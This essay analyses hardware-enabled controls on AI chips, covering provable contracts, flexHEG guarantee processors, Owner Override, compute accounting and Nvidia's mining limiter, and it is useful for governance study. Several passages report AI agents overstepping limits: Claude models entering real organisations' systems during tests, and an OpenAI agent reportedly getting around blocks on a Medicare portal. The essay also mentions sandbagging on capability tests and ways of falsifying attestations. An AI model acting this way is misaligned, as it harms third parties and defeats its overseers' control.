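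An off switch for a company's AI serves the company if the company controls the switch, but not if a government does. The 86% who wanted an off switch may have had either kind in mind. Opponents of drunk-driving detectors call them "kill switches" as an insult, perhaps because they would stop voters' own cars.

Many people would accept government control over AI companies too. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 people in which 80% favoured letting the federal government block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. But only 49% said the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with a company about safety, and 16% chose the company.

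Only one of these polls concerned the chips themselves. The AI Policy Institute's *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 60% of 1,023 likely voters supported the Chip Security Act and 15% opposed it. By the institute's description, companies that sell advanced AI chips abroad would have to add security checks and report any sign that their chips were reaching banned countries or users.

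According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, those checks could include location verification, in which a chip periodically contacts a server to confirm roughly where it is. But the bill doesn't require chips to stop working in the wrong place. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, quotes a clause stating that it does not require "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The poll therefore shows support for tracking chips to keep them from foreign adversaries, which is more like preventing theft than blocking a chip's lawful owner.

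### What general polls can and cannot show

In general polls, large majorities of Americans want AI companies to follow safety rules. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults support independent safety standards for AI companies even if they slow development. Gallup asked about a similar trade-off and found that 80% would keep rules on AI safety and data security. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a September poll of 2,140 adults in which about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. That poll used a randomly recruited panel, and the AI Policy Institute got similar results from volunteers in online panels, so the agreement doesn't depend on one way of finding respondents.

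Gallup didn't ask about specific rules, so the general support it found doesn't show which ones people would accept. The conservatives in the focus groups distrusted bureaucracy and preferred particular measures to "more regulation", which suggests they might accept a narrowly defined hardware rule.

It is less clear whom people would trust to decide what a restrictive chip blocks. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In the poll that Labow describes, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one. A liberal woman in one of the focus groups asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" People may agree that dangerous AI should be blocked and still reject anyone proposed to control the blocking.

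### Most respondents would never own the chip

Companies buy most AI chips, and they are the intended targets of these restrictions. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues for concentrating on large AI developers rather than start-ups and academic researchers. Most people are therefore in a position like that of pedestrians near a self-driving car that would sacrifice its passengers to save them. A chip that blocks unsafe AI might protect them while restricting someone else. The car surveys suggest that approval would be high among the public and that buyers would be much less enthusiastic.

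No comparable survey of chip buyers seems to exist. Companies might be less prone to reactance than individuals, since they can treat a restriction as a business cost and compare it with the alternatives. They might also support a rule that binds their competitors equally, as the logic of a social dilemma suggests, though respondents in the car surveys rejected that kind of rule.

Respondents also had no experience with such a chip. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls enforcement built into hardware "largely theoretical". People's statements about a device can be fairly accurate once they have used it, as the early trial of the seat-belt interlock showed. A rating of an imaginary product from 1 to 100 is much weaker evidence, because respondents don't have to pay for the product or live with its mistakes.

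People would probably be less tolerant of hardware restrictions than they are of the nudges in surveys. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compared defaults that people could opt out of with mandates on three subjects, including retirement saving. Each time, a majority preferred the default, by 32 to 50 percentage points. A sealed chip that enforced a safety setting would resemble a mandate, while a setting that came switched on but that the owner could turn off would resemble a default.

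## Whom would hardware that blocks unsafe AI actions serve?

Hardware that blocks unsafe AI actions could protect or restrict its owner, depending on what it blocks and who writes its rules. One of the two main proposals, provable contracts, would bind everyone who owns powerful hardware. In the other, the flexHEG chip, the rules could come from the owner, a government or a group of governments.

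### Programs that carry a proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, proposed provable contracts as a way to control AI systems more capable than people. They rely on the fact that a mathematical proof can be very hard to find but easy to check. The process has four steps:

1. People, with help from AI, write a formal specification, a set of rules precise enough for a computer to check.
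2. An AI system writes a program, along with a proof that the program obeys the specification. Computer scientists call this proof-carrying code, an idea that George Necula put forward in a 1998 thesis.
3. Secure hardware checks the proof before the program runs.
4. If the proof is valid, the program runs. If it is missing or wrong, the hardware refuses.

The checker can be very simple. Tegmark and Omohundro cite one for the proof language Metamath that takes about 300 lines of code. People have to trust only the specification, the checker and the hardware that runs it. They don't have to trust the AI that wrote the program or follow its proof, which may be far too long for a person to read.

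Other machines could use the same check. Tegmark and Omohundro consider a terrorist group that uses AI to design a virus and drones to spread it. The AI chips would not run a program without a safety certificate, the DNA synthesiser would not make the virus, and the drones would not fly.

They want governments to make this compulsory. Every provider of "sufficiently powerful hardware" would have to ensure that the hardware ran only code with a proof of compliance, under standards agreed by society. They compare this to drug approval, in which a company has to satisfy government-appointed experts before it can sell a drug, except that the hardware would enforce the rule. One aim is to stop people from downloading an open AI model and misusing it on their own chips, so owners must not be able to lift the rule.

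Owners might have to give up a lot. Today's leading AI models are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers rather than written instructions. Tegmark and Omohundro think these networks are generally too messy to prove much about. They expect other AI systems to translate what a network has learned into ordinary code, and to prove things about that code instead. Until that works, a chip that required proof of anything complicated about a model's behaviour would not run the models that companies buy AI chips for. Training new models would also be difficult, because developers have to run a network many times before it has learned anything worth translating.

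### The flexHEG design

FlexHEGs would pair each AI chip with a second chip, the guarantee processor, instead of requiring a proof from every program. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) set out the design for ARIA, a British government research agency, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. The two chips sit in a sealed enclosure, and all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can inspect the data, encrypt it or stop the AI chip from working.

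If someone tries to open the enclosure, a tamper-detection system wipes the secrets on both chips, including the key that the guarantee processor uses to sign its reports. Without that key, the device can no longer pass as genuine. A stricter version would also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses in it. The tamper system is separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

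The guarantee processor can also make updates compulsory. For example, it might shut down the AI chip unless the owner installs an update every three months. Updates would fix security holes, but they could also bring new rules, and an owner who disliked them couldn't keep the old ones. HP printer owners, by contrast, could refuse an update that blocked cheap ink and keep printing.

The most important question for the owner is who can approve an update. The guarantee processor accepts new rules only if the right parties have signed them cryptographically. According to Petrie and colleagues, those parties could range "from simply the owner of the chip up to a quorum of states". The hardware could be the same in both cases.

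A flexHEG can report what the chip has done without enforcing any rules, as a more detailed form of remote attestation. The owner could again decline to send the report, but a government or business partner might penalise the refusal. Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that reporting also needs less physical protection, because tampering only has to leave visible evidence. A device that enforces a rule about future use has to disable itself before an attacker gets through.

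The original idea came from David Dalrymple, one of Petrie's co-authors, and was more ambitious. The chips would enforce rules that many countries had agreed on, without reporting to anyone. Petrie and colleagues concluded that early versions could not achieve this. They thought the best way to keep the spirit of the idea was probably to use the chips for reporting, perhaps along with voluntary commitments by owners, and to drop compulsory updates.

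In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) also want enforcement limited to specialised AI chips, not people's personal devices.

### One device, four uses

Suppose a company owns a data centre full of flexHEG chips. It trains its own AI model there and rents spare chips to customers. It also runs AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as searching websites or running programs. The same device could block four different things, and whom it blocks, who can change the rule and who benefits differ in each case.

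| What the device stops | Whom it blocks | Who can change the rule | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the company's model | Outsiders and dishonest staff | The owner | The owner, and anyone whom a thief might use the model to harm |
| The company's agent exceeding its instructions | The owner's own software | The owner | The owner, and people whose systems the agent might enter |
| A cloud customer's forbidden work | A user who doesn't own the chips | The owner, or a government | The owner or the public, at the customer's expense |
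| The company's own training run exceeding a limit | The owner | One or more governments | The public, and the owner if rivals face the same limit |

Theft is the simplest case. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The guarantee processor can encrypt the weights before they leave the enclosure, so only devices on the owner's list can read them. An employee who steals a copy gets scrambled data.

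But a government could use the same encryption to require that models above a certain size never leave approved chips. The company then couldn't publish its model or move it to a competitor's hardware. That restriction would serve a third party, even though it would also protect the model from theft.

The device could restrict cloud customers to certain models with their safeguards attached, or block large training runs they have no permission for. Customers would lose some freedom, but the guarantee processor can check these limits without showing their data to the cloud company. In that respect, the device also protects users from the owner, as confidential computing does.

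Chipmakers might want to set rules too. Some customers have bought large numbers of Nvidia's gaming chips and linked them to train AI, which breaches Nvidia's terms of service. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that hardware restrictions could help companies enforce such terms and keep each product in its intended market. For a buyer who wanted the cheaper chip, this would be ordinary vendor lock-in, even if the hardware also enforced safety rules.

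The fourth use requires many chips to work together, because training a large model can take thousands of them. Each guarantee processor counts the calculations its chip has contributed and attaches a signed receipt to the result. The next processor adds its own count. If a further step would take the total over the limit, the processors block it. They could also require safety tests at set points and stop the training if the model failed.

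Petrie and colleagues suggest why an owner might want such hardware. They argue that companies and countries may take risks with AI because they expect their rivals to, and that limits everyone can verify would remove this pressure. An owner could volunteer for such limits by making what the paper calls a binding commitment, which locks in a rule for a fixed period and lets outsiders confirm that it is in force. This kind of restriction is hard to classify as either serving the owner or serving third parties, because the device blocks its owner but only under a rule the owner chose.

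Petrie and colleagues expect demand for model security, together with American export controls, to drive the first versions of this hardware. Governments could then require it in some data centres, and international rules might follow. A company that bought the chips to protect its models from theft might later find them limiting its own training runs. Whether an update could impose such limits without the company's consent would depend on whose signatures the chips accepted when it bought them.

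### Why a company might restrain its own agents

In 2026 AI agents entered computer systems that their operators had not meant them to touch. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases involving Claude, the company's family of AI models, all during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error connected them to the real internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on released versions.

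Anthropic took a long time to find out what had happened. It first searched about 141,000 records of tests and identified three incidents, which it announced in July. In August it found a fourth, from January. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed both its own operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

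A company in this position has good reason to want a block that stops an unsafe action as it happens. If the owner had set the chips to refuse outside connections, the mistake in the test setup would have mattered much less. Ordinary network equipment can also block these connections. The argument for putting the rule in a separate, sealed processor is that an agent skilled at breaking into computers might get around a software block but would find the hardware much harder to alter.

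An agent often needs internet access to do its job, which makes the rule harder to write. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access in a test of Claude Mythos 5. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A total block on internet access would have made the test impossible to run as designed, so the owner would have needed a narrower rule, such as a list of systems the agent could contact. Tegmark and Omohundro list a general version of this as an open research problem. They ask whether hardware could limit every program to the access its legitimate purpose requires.

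This use easily passes Schoen's test, since it doesn't treat the owner as an attacker. The agent is like an employee whose company laptop blocks certain sites. But many companies rent the chips their agents run on. In that case, the restriction would serve the cloud company rather than the customer unless the cloud company let each customer set the rule.

### A chip cannot see intent

Aarne and Petrie doubt that any set of flexHEG rules could simply detect and prevent malicious use, because a chip can examine a calculation but not what someone plans to do with the result. For example, the chip could not reliably distinguish a company searching its own computer system for flaws to repair from a criminal running the same search to break in.

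This matters more for some uses than for others. The guarantee processor only has to check whether the receiving device is on a list to prevent theft, and only has to count to enforce a training limit. It is much harder to judge whether a cloud customer means harm, or whether an agent has gone beyond what its owner wanted.

An incident in Australia shows how hard that judgment can be. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files on a government portal for Medicare statistics. The agent was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026), so a list of approved websites might well have included the portal. Forlini's *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know about the incident for months.

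Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said the agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly stopped its requests. But *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that the site's archived code pointed to an address that required no login, so the agent may not have needed a workaround. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought it unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. OpenAI said only that its models "took actions we did not intend". If experts still disagreed three months later about whether this was a hack, a chip could hardly have made that judgment while the agent was working.

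Aarne and Petrie suggest rules that avoid the question of intent. A chip could:

- work only when it is close enough to a trusted server, which makes smuggled chips less useful
- run only approved models with their safeguards switched on
- require a licence that some authority has to keep renewing
- block large training runs unless the user has specific permission
- refuse to process certain dangerous biological data

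A chip can check all of these, but they are crude. The chip would block an honest researcher whose program isn't on the approved list but not a criminal with a valid licence.

Aarne and Petrie consider having a trusted third party judge the context instead of the chip, but warn that this party would gain significant power. Because it would judge each case, it could shut down one company's work and allow another's, whereas fixed rules apply equally to every owner. Owners would therefore have to trust the party's judgment as well as its rules.

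Proof-carrying code has the same difficulty, because a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. A rule that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials is fairly easy to specify, but nobody yet knows how to specify "Don't harm humans". Tegmark and Omohundro reply that the easy rules are worth having in the meantime, and that seems right. But most of their easy examples, such as keeping out hackers and protecting private data, would serve the hardware's owner. Apart from blunt limits on computing power, the rules that would best justify restricting every owner's hardware are the hardest to write.

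Testing a model's behaviour could fill part of the gap. The chips might refuse to continue training a model that scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. But a developer could train the model to underperform on that test, and Petrie and colleagues describe preventing this as a very difficult open problem. Aarne and Petrie also suggest requiring developers to use a minimum amount of computing power to supervise each model they deploy. A chip could measure the amount of computing power more easily than the quality of the supervision.

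### Who pays when the chip blocks the wrong thing?

When the hardware blocks an action, the owner usually bears the loss first, because idle chips still cost money and a halted training run can delay a product. If the chips are rented out through the cloud, the customer loses the work and may stop renting from the owner.

Petrie and Aarne want false alarms to be rare, both when the device checks rules and when it looks for tampering. Their rough guess is that AI developers could tolerate an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations required the device, and 20% if it had high-level support. For a $10 billion data centre, that is $100 million to $2 billion. Nobody can measure how often the device would wrongly block work until it is in use at scale.

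False alarms about tampering could be especially expensive. A driver could move a bag of groceries that a seat-belt interlock detected as a passenger, but a flexHEG that misclassified a fault or a repair as an attack could wipe its keys or, in the strictest version, destroy the chip.

How strict the rule is likely to be also depends on who bears the losses. A government that limits training runs doesn't bear the losses from blocking lawful work, but voters may blame it for a disaster, so it has reason to be too strict. A company restraining its own agents loses money whenever the block stops useful work, while outsiders suffer much of the harm if an agent breaks into their systems, so a rule that suits the company may be too loose for everyone else.

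Provable contracts would put more of the burden on owners, because the chip would refuse any program that lacked a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if no proof of safety exists, there must be some way for the program to do harm, and that a sufficiently capable AI may find it. But a proof can exist without anyone having found it, so the chip would refuse some safe programs. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that the cost could be very large, and ask whether ensuring human survival would be worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. They want the companies that sell and deploy AI to take responsibility for proving it safe, as drug companies do for medicines. Unlike the chip, however, a drug regulator can weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks and listen to the company's case.

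Some of the people the rules are meant to stop will avoid them. Petrie and colleagues expect that determined groups will always be able to get some chips without the device. This matters less for limits on the largest training runs, which need more chips than a small group is likely to obtain. But a search for software flaws may need far fewer. If flexHEGs blocked such searches, criminals could run them on other hardware, and the rule would mostly hinder people trying to fix their own systems, just as DRM mainly burdened honest buyers.

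## Can owners keep the last word without defeating the safety rule?

Owners can keep the last word over hardware that protects them from thieves, malware and their own staff, but a rule meant to bind owners fails if they can overrule it. Owner Override, Seth Schoen's 2003 proposal to stop computers from enforcing other people's policies on their owners, has this problem. Several compromises give owners part of what they want, and the most promising lets them do what they like with their chips but prevents them from lying about what they have done.

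### How Owner Override works

When another computer asks for an attestation, the TPM signs the contents of its registers, which record the software that has started. Schoen's *Give TCPA an Owner Override* proposed one change, which would let an owner who was physically at the machine make the TPM sign a report as if the registers held values the owner chose.

Suppose a bank accepts only one web browser and a customer prefers another:

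1. The customer installs the other browser, and the TPM records it accurately.
2. The bank asks for an attestation.
3. The customer enters the owner's credentials at the keyboard and picks the values that the approved browser would have produced.
4. The TPM signs those values, and the bank can't tell the result from an accurate report.

If a virus replaces the browser instead, it can't use the override, because it has no credentials and isn't at the keyboard. The report therefore shows the altered software, and the bank can refuse the connection. The bank can detect changes made without the owner's knowledge, but not changes the owner made. At work, the employer owns the computers and holds the credentials, so employees couldn't use the override to escape company policy.

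Schoen (2003), in *EFF Comments on LT Policy on Owner/User Choice and Control 0.8*, compared this to the secret ballot, borrowing the analogy from the economist Thomas Schelling. Nobody can usefully threaten voters who can't prove how they voted. Similarly, a website can't punish people for their choice of software if they can't prove what they are running.

Schoen compared computers with no attestation, with attestation, and with attestation plus an override. In outline, the comparison comes to this:

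| | No attestation | Attestation | Attestation with override |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bank can detect that a virus has altered a customer's software | No | Yes | Yes |
| An employer can reliably check the software on its own computers | With difficulty | Yes | Yes |
| A company can shut out owners who use a rival's software | With difficulty | Yes | With difficulty |
| A publisher can enforce DRM against the owner | With difficulty | Yes | With difficulty |
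| A game publisher can keep out cheats | No | Yes | No |
| A research project can trust results from strangers' computers | No | Yes | No |
| Software can stop owners from making certain mistakes | With difficulty | Yes | With difficulty |

Schoen openly gave up the uses in the last three rows, arguing that owners would lose nothing they already had. Stefan Bechtold, who blogged about trusted computing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, was more concerned about the losses. In *Owner Override and Distributed Computing* (2003), he pointed out that projects that spread a calculation over many people's computers need to identify and exclude malicious participants. Enforcing a limit on AI training also requires a way to identify and exclude them.

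### The same override on an AI chip

Suppose the flexHEG chips in the company's data centre have an override, and an intruder alters the software on some of them so that the company's model would leave the enclosure unencrypted. The company's servers request an attestation from each chip before sending it the model. The altered chips return a fingerprint that doesn't match any the servers accept, so the servers send them nothing. The override does no harm here, because the company has no reason to use it to give its own servers a false attestation.

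Suppose a government limits the size of training runs, and the company wants to train a model twice as large as the limit allows. It overrides the reports so that they show half the real amount of computation. The regulator then receives a false figure with a valid signature from genuine hardware.

Chips that block the run themselves wouldn't solve this. If the owner can make one chip sign a false receipt for its calculations, the next chip starts counting from the wrong number and lets the run continue.

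An override would also hurt a company that obeyed the limit, because the regulator would have no more reason to believe its reports than those of a company that cheated. Similarly, voters who can't prove how they voted can't reassure anyone about their vote.

Schoen soon noticed that the override weakens protection even when the owner and recipient trust each other. Schoen (2003), in *Difference between TCPA-Hardware and a smart card*, described an attacker who has taken over a bank customer's computer and routes its connection through a second machine with its own genuine TPM. The customer's TPM accurately reports the tampering. The attacker discards that report and uses the override on the second machine to sign a clean one. The bank sees a real TPM's signature and doesn't know that it comes from the wrong TPM.

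The bank can solve this by learning beforehand which TPM belongs to which customer. That is inconvenient for a bank with millions of customers, but a company's IT department can easily keep a list of its own machines. A data centre could do the same with its AI chips, so owners like these would keep the protection against theft and malware.

### How sharp is the conflict?

When outsiders distrust the owner, the owner can't keep the last word without defeating the safety rule. If the owner can rewrite a report, outsiders can trust it only as much as they trust the owner, and a cleverer override wouldn't change that. But this conflict arises only when someone else sets the rule, and many useful restrictions don't need to be enforced against the owner. A company can lock its models against thieves, confine its own AI agents and set limits for its cloud customers while keeping the power to lift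 all of those rules.

Having the last word can mean deciding what the machine does or deciding what other people can find out about it. Owner Override protects owners' control over what the machine does by letting them decide what others can find out. A regulator may need to take away only their control over what others can find out. A company that can train whatever it likes but can't hide what it trains still runs its own machines, although it may face a penalty afterwards.

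Some owners would also want to give up the last word for a while. The blog Unlimited Freedom's *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003) argued that Schoen had overlooked services that could exist only if providers could trust strangers' computers. The binding commitments that Petrie and colleagues describe might offer AI companies a similar benefit. Each company could lock in a limit on condition that its rivals did too. They could start by taking turns committing a few chips at a time. If they renewed each commitment well before it expired, a refusal to renew would give the others some warning. These commitments would not be binding if owners had a permanent override on their chips.

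### Was the override unworkable, or just unnecessary?

The blog Unlimited Freedom argued that the override made attestation pointless and that leaving attestation out would be simpler. It compared the override to fixing the limitations of digital certificates by letting anyone forge them. The blog also argued that Schoen had blamed the wrong feature for lock-in, since a program can use sealed storage to keep a customer's documents from ever opening in a rival's software. Bechtold similarly argued in *Owner Override* that a service could hide a secret in its approved program's sealed storage and deal only with programs that could supply it.

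Both were right that the override wouldn't end lock-in, but attestation would still be useful because the report would still expose a virus. Schoen was also willing to drop attestation, and in 2004 listed using only sealed storage as one of four possible designs. The owner would start the computer from a trusted disk and seal a secret. If the computer could later unseal that secret, this would prove that nobody had altered the computer. Only the owner, or someone who trusted the owner, would know what the secret meant, so the design could reveal tampering by intruders but couldn't hold the owner to a rule.

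Other people thought owners would override the restrictions without permission. When CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing*, a Princeton blog post, endorsed Schoen's idea, a reader commented that people would be selling hardware modifications within weeks, as had happened with game consoles. Another commenter replied that owners shouldn't have to attack their own computers, that hardware attacks cost far more than software ones, and that selling the modifications might break US copyright law. This commenter also warned that later hardware might be harder to modify, which seems right, since flexHEGs are supposed to wipe their keys when someone opens them.

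Manufacturers never took up the override. Schoen reported that none had shown much interest, and that some worried about fraudsters talking owners into using it. In 2006, someone outside the industry wrote in a mailing-list post, *TPM & disk crypto*, that they had still heard of no serious effort to build it.

### Reports that only a court can open

In September 2003, a few days before Schoen's paper came out, Klaus Kursawe and Christian Stüble proposed a middle way in *Improving End-user Security and Trustworthiness of TCG-Platforms*. Their scheme would let owners substitute the values in a report, but the TPM would add the true values, encrypted so that only its manufacturer could read them. If a customer later sued the bank over a missing payment, the manufacturer or the court could decrypt the record and see whether the customer had used the approved software.

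In *Owner Override III*, Bechtold explained the effect in terms of who bears the risk. The bank can't turn customers away for using other software, but customers who use it must bear any loss it causes. Bechtold doubted that this would be enough for a service that needs to know what it is dealing with before it starts.

On an AI chip, the company could still run what it liked without asking anyone. A regulator couldn't stop a forbidden training run, but could prove afterwards that it had happened. That might deter a company with money and a reputation to lose. It wouldn't help much if the run produced something that did irreversible damage, or if nobody had grounds to go to court until the damage was done. The chipmaker would also hold a key to all its customers' private records, so they would have to trust it not to look.

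### Rules about what people may do with reports

Bechtold himself suggested keeping the hardware as it was and restricting the services. They would always get true reports but could refuse a customer only for security reasons. AOL, for example, couldn't have kept Yahoo's messaging program off its network if the program was just as secure. The settlement of the US antitrust case against Microsoft had similarly let the company withhold details of its security technology for security reasons, but not to block competitors.

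This approach doesn't weaken enforcement, because the reports stay accurate. But owners keep only as much control as a court or regulator will defend, and Bechtold admitted that companies could easily pass off commercial motives as security concerns. Deere's defence of its repair locks on environmental grounds suggests that this is a real danger.

Voluntary rules would be weaker still. The Trusted Computing Group's 2004 draft principles condemned using market power to force people to attest, except where it was "completely appropriate". The draft suggested that a bank might go out of business if it didn't insist on attestation, but Schoen pointed out that no bank insisted on it at the time. The principles also had no means of enforcement.

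Even an approved-software list drawn up in good faith can shut out small competitors. Schoen estimated that it might cost millions of dollars to show that an unfamiliar system was as secure as a familiar one, and the recipient of the reports has little reason to pay for that. AI companies with unusual software could face the same problem if a regulator tested only the most common systems.

### Checking without blocking

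Aarne and Petrie stress that if flexHEGs only reported and never enforced, owners could use their chips without restrictions and would always know what the chips were reporting.

A regulator would mostly want to know what a company had not done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a way to check this, called compute accounting. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which gives it 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified records account for 7 million of those hours, 200,000 are left over. The regulator can then conclude, without seeing the company's code, that no forbidden training run needing 3 million chip-hours took place there that month.

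The records have to be complete, though. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that an owner could hide some of them, a chip that has been tampered with could exchange data without logging it, and an ordinary processor that has been tampered with could send unlogged instructions to an AI chip that has not.

The main loss is the ability to prevent misuse. Reports work through the threat of fines, sanctions or a halt to chip sales. Aarne and Petrie concede that the people most likely to misuse AI are the least likely to care about these penalties, and a criminal group with smuggled chips would not report.

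Between governments, though, checking may hold up better than blocking. Aarne and Petrie model two rival states that have agreed to limit AI. Let *W* be the value a state puts on winning an AI race, where keeping the agreement is worth 1. Let *p* be the chance that a race would end in catastrophe for both, and *q* the chance that the first state to break the agreement would win if it didn't. Breaking the agreement pays only if

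*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* > 1.

If *W* is 1.5 and *p* is 10%, *q* has to be above about 74%. With reports alone, a state that catches its rival cheating can start racing immediately, which keeps *q* down. If chips enforced the rules instead, a state that had secretly broken its own locks would get a head start while its rival's chips were still locked. Losing the race is no better than catastrophe in the model, and nobody can measure *W* or *p*, so the model is more useful for comparing the two kinds of agreement than for predicting whether either would last.

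Petrie and colleagues say that chips that only report would give governments no coercive power they don't already have. Schoen's ballot argument suggests otherwise, because governments can demand more from people who can prove things. This objection is stronger for a private person choosing a browser than for a company training a model that could harm millions of people. But a government could also ask for proof from the same chips on matters unrelated to safety.

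### Who signs the rules?

If the chips do enforce rules, owners can at least avoid depending on a single government. In the simplest version of Aarne and Petrie's scheme, a few major states or blocs must all sign any change to the rules. If they can't agree on an update in time, a majority of them can extend the old rules so that the chips don't lock down.

This protects a company from a government that wants to use the chips against a foreign competitor or a political opponent. It gives the company no say, although Aarne and Petrie think the largest multinationals might bargain for a vote under majority voting. Enforcement becomes slower and looser, because the state most willing to take risks can veto any tighter rule. A state that had secretly evaded the rules could also veto the update that would stop it.

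Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system of this kind would have "significant potential for abuse", and that whoever set the rules could very easily exert great power over how people used the chips. Operating licences are especially risky because a government could shut down a company by declining to renew its licence. To prevent this, the chips could accept a licence from any one of several major states, so that a company would be shut down only if all of them refused. Location checks have a similar weakness because whoever runs the trusted servers could ignore requests from a particular company's chips, though anonymous requests would make that harder.

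They also argue that governments frightened enough to want flexHEGs would impose some oversight anyway, probably with less privacy. That is plausible for reporting but less convincing for enforcement, because a government that inherits a working lock can misuse it far more easily than one that has to build it first.

The best protection for owners would be a permanent limit on future rules. Dalrymple's original idea included one, but Petrie and colleagues doubt that early devices could have it. Engineers would have to define terms such as "backdoor" precisely, in software that nobody could later correct, and governments might not agree to be bound by the limit. A simpler version would let owners refuse updates. Owners would then install only the updates that gave them more freedom, so the rules could loosen but never tighten. Regulators would therefore have to start with very strict rules,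 and they couldn't force anyone to fix a security hole.

### Can owners check what they have bought?

Petrie and colleagues want the whole design to be open, so that owners and rival governments can see which rules the device can enforce. This answers a worry Schoen raised in 2003, that a cryptographic chip could secretly leak its owner's data through the reports it signs.

A factory might build something other than the design that inspectors reviewed, so Aarne and Petrie suggest that they also examine a random sample of finished devices in detail, perhaps one in 1,000. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If 100 were compromised, it would be only about 10%, and a thief might need just one to steal a model. Alternatively, every device could contain a processor from each of two rival blocs and stop working if the processors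 gave different results. That would cost more, but neither bloc would have to trust the other's factory.

Openness does little to weaken enforcement and would probably make governments more willing to rely on the chips. But it only informs owners and gives them no control. As Schoen observed of software licences, companies often restrict their customers quite openly.

### Uses that stay free

Some exemptions would give owners the last word over part of what they do. Authorities could sign particular programs as safe, such as an approved AI model with its safeguards or a common scientific simulation, and the chips would run these even if the owner's licence expired. Companies might then need a licence only to develop new models, not to run approved ones. That would suit most owners, since people object most to locks that interrupt something they already do.

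Petrie and colleagues warn that nobody could withdraw this kind of approval, even though people sometimes discover what a model can do long after its release. Someone would also have to decide who could sign approvals, because a state that could approve its own programs could exempt itself from the rules.

Small groups of chips could be free to run anything. The device would check that it belonged to a small cluster with slow connections to the outside, so that the cluster couldn't secretly be part of a larger one. The limit would roughly match the computing power that criminals could get anyway, since restricting honest owners below that level would achieve little. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt consumer graphics cards altogether. They argue that anyone buying enough cards to rival a data centre would attract attention.

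Hobbyists, universities and small businesses would then keep full control of their machines. Enforcement would no longer reach small-scale misuse, such as adapting a stolen model. Aarne and Petrie think this is tolerable if the most powerful models never leave approved chips. Developers might also train parts of a larger system on separate small clusters and combine the parts later, though the result would probably be weaker than a single large model.

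The exemption would become more generous over time even if nobody changed it, because better methods let developers do more with the same chips. Regulators could respond by lowering the size limit for new devices. Lowering it for existing devices would take away a freedom their owners already had, and it might not be possible, because regulators can't easily correct a guarantee they have no power to revoke.

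## How have chipmakers, buyers and governments reacted to controls on AI chips?

Chipmakers have fought controls that could stop an AI chip from working, but have slowly given way on software that reports where a chip is. Some buyers say they will accept that software if it helps them get chips. The US Congress is close to requiring location checks on exported AI chips, and China has treated such checks as a security threat. Nvidia, the American company at the centre of the dispute, had earlier put its own restriction on gaming cards.

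### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, gamers could rarely find graphics cards at normal prices, partly because the cards were good at mining ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Mining meant repeating one kind of calculation billions of times for a chance of a reward. In February, Nvidia announced that its new GeForce RTX 3060, with a list price of $329, would recognise this calculation and do it at about half speed. Games would not be slowed. The chip, its firmware and its driver software checked one another so that owners couldn't easily remove the limit.

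From May 2021, Nvidia added the limiter to new units of most of its other current gaming cards and labelled them "Lite Hash Rate", so buyers could tell which cards had it. It also sold miners a separate line of cards with no video output. These brought in about $550 million in the fiscal year to January 2022.

The limiter blocked the card's owner under a rule that only Nvidia could change. Gamers were supposed to benefit from better supply, and Nvidia benefited too because it could sell different products to gamers and miners. People who used the same card for gaming and mining lost income, and gamers would have no use for miners' old cards.

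Many gamers liked the limiter's aim but doubted it would work, and prices stayed well above list for the rest of 2021. Miners disliked the limiter and paid extra for older cards without it. Within weeks of the launch, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that left the limiter out. Hackers who stole Nvidia's data in February 2022 demanded that the company remove the limiter. By May 2022, mining software could run the restricted cards at close to full speed.

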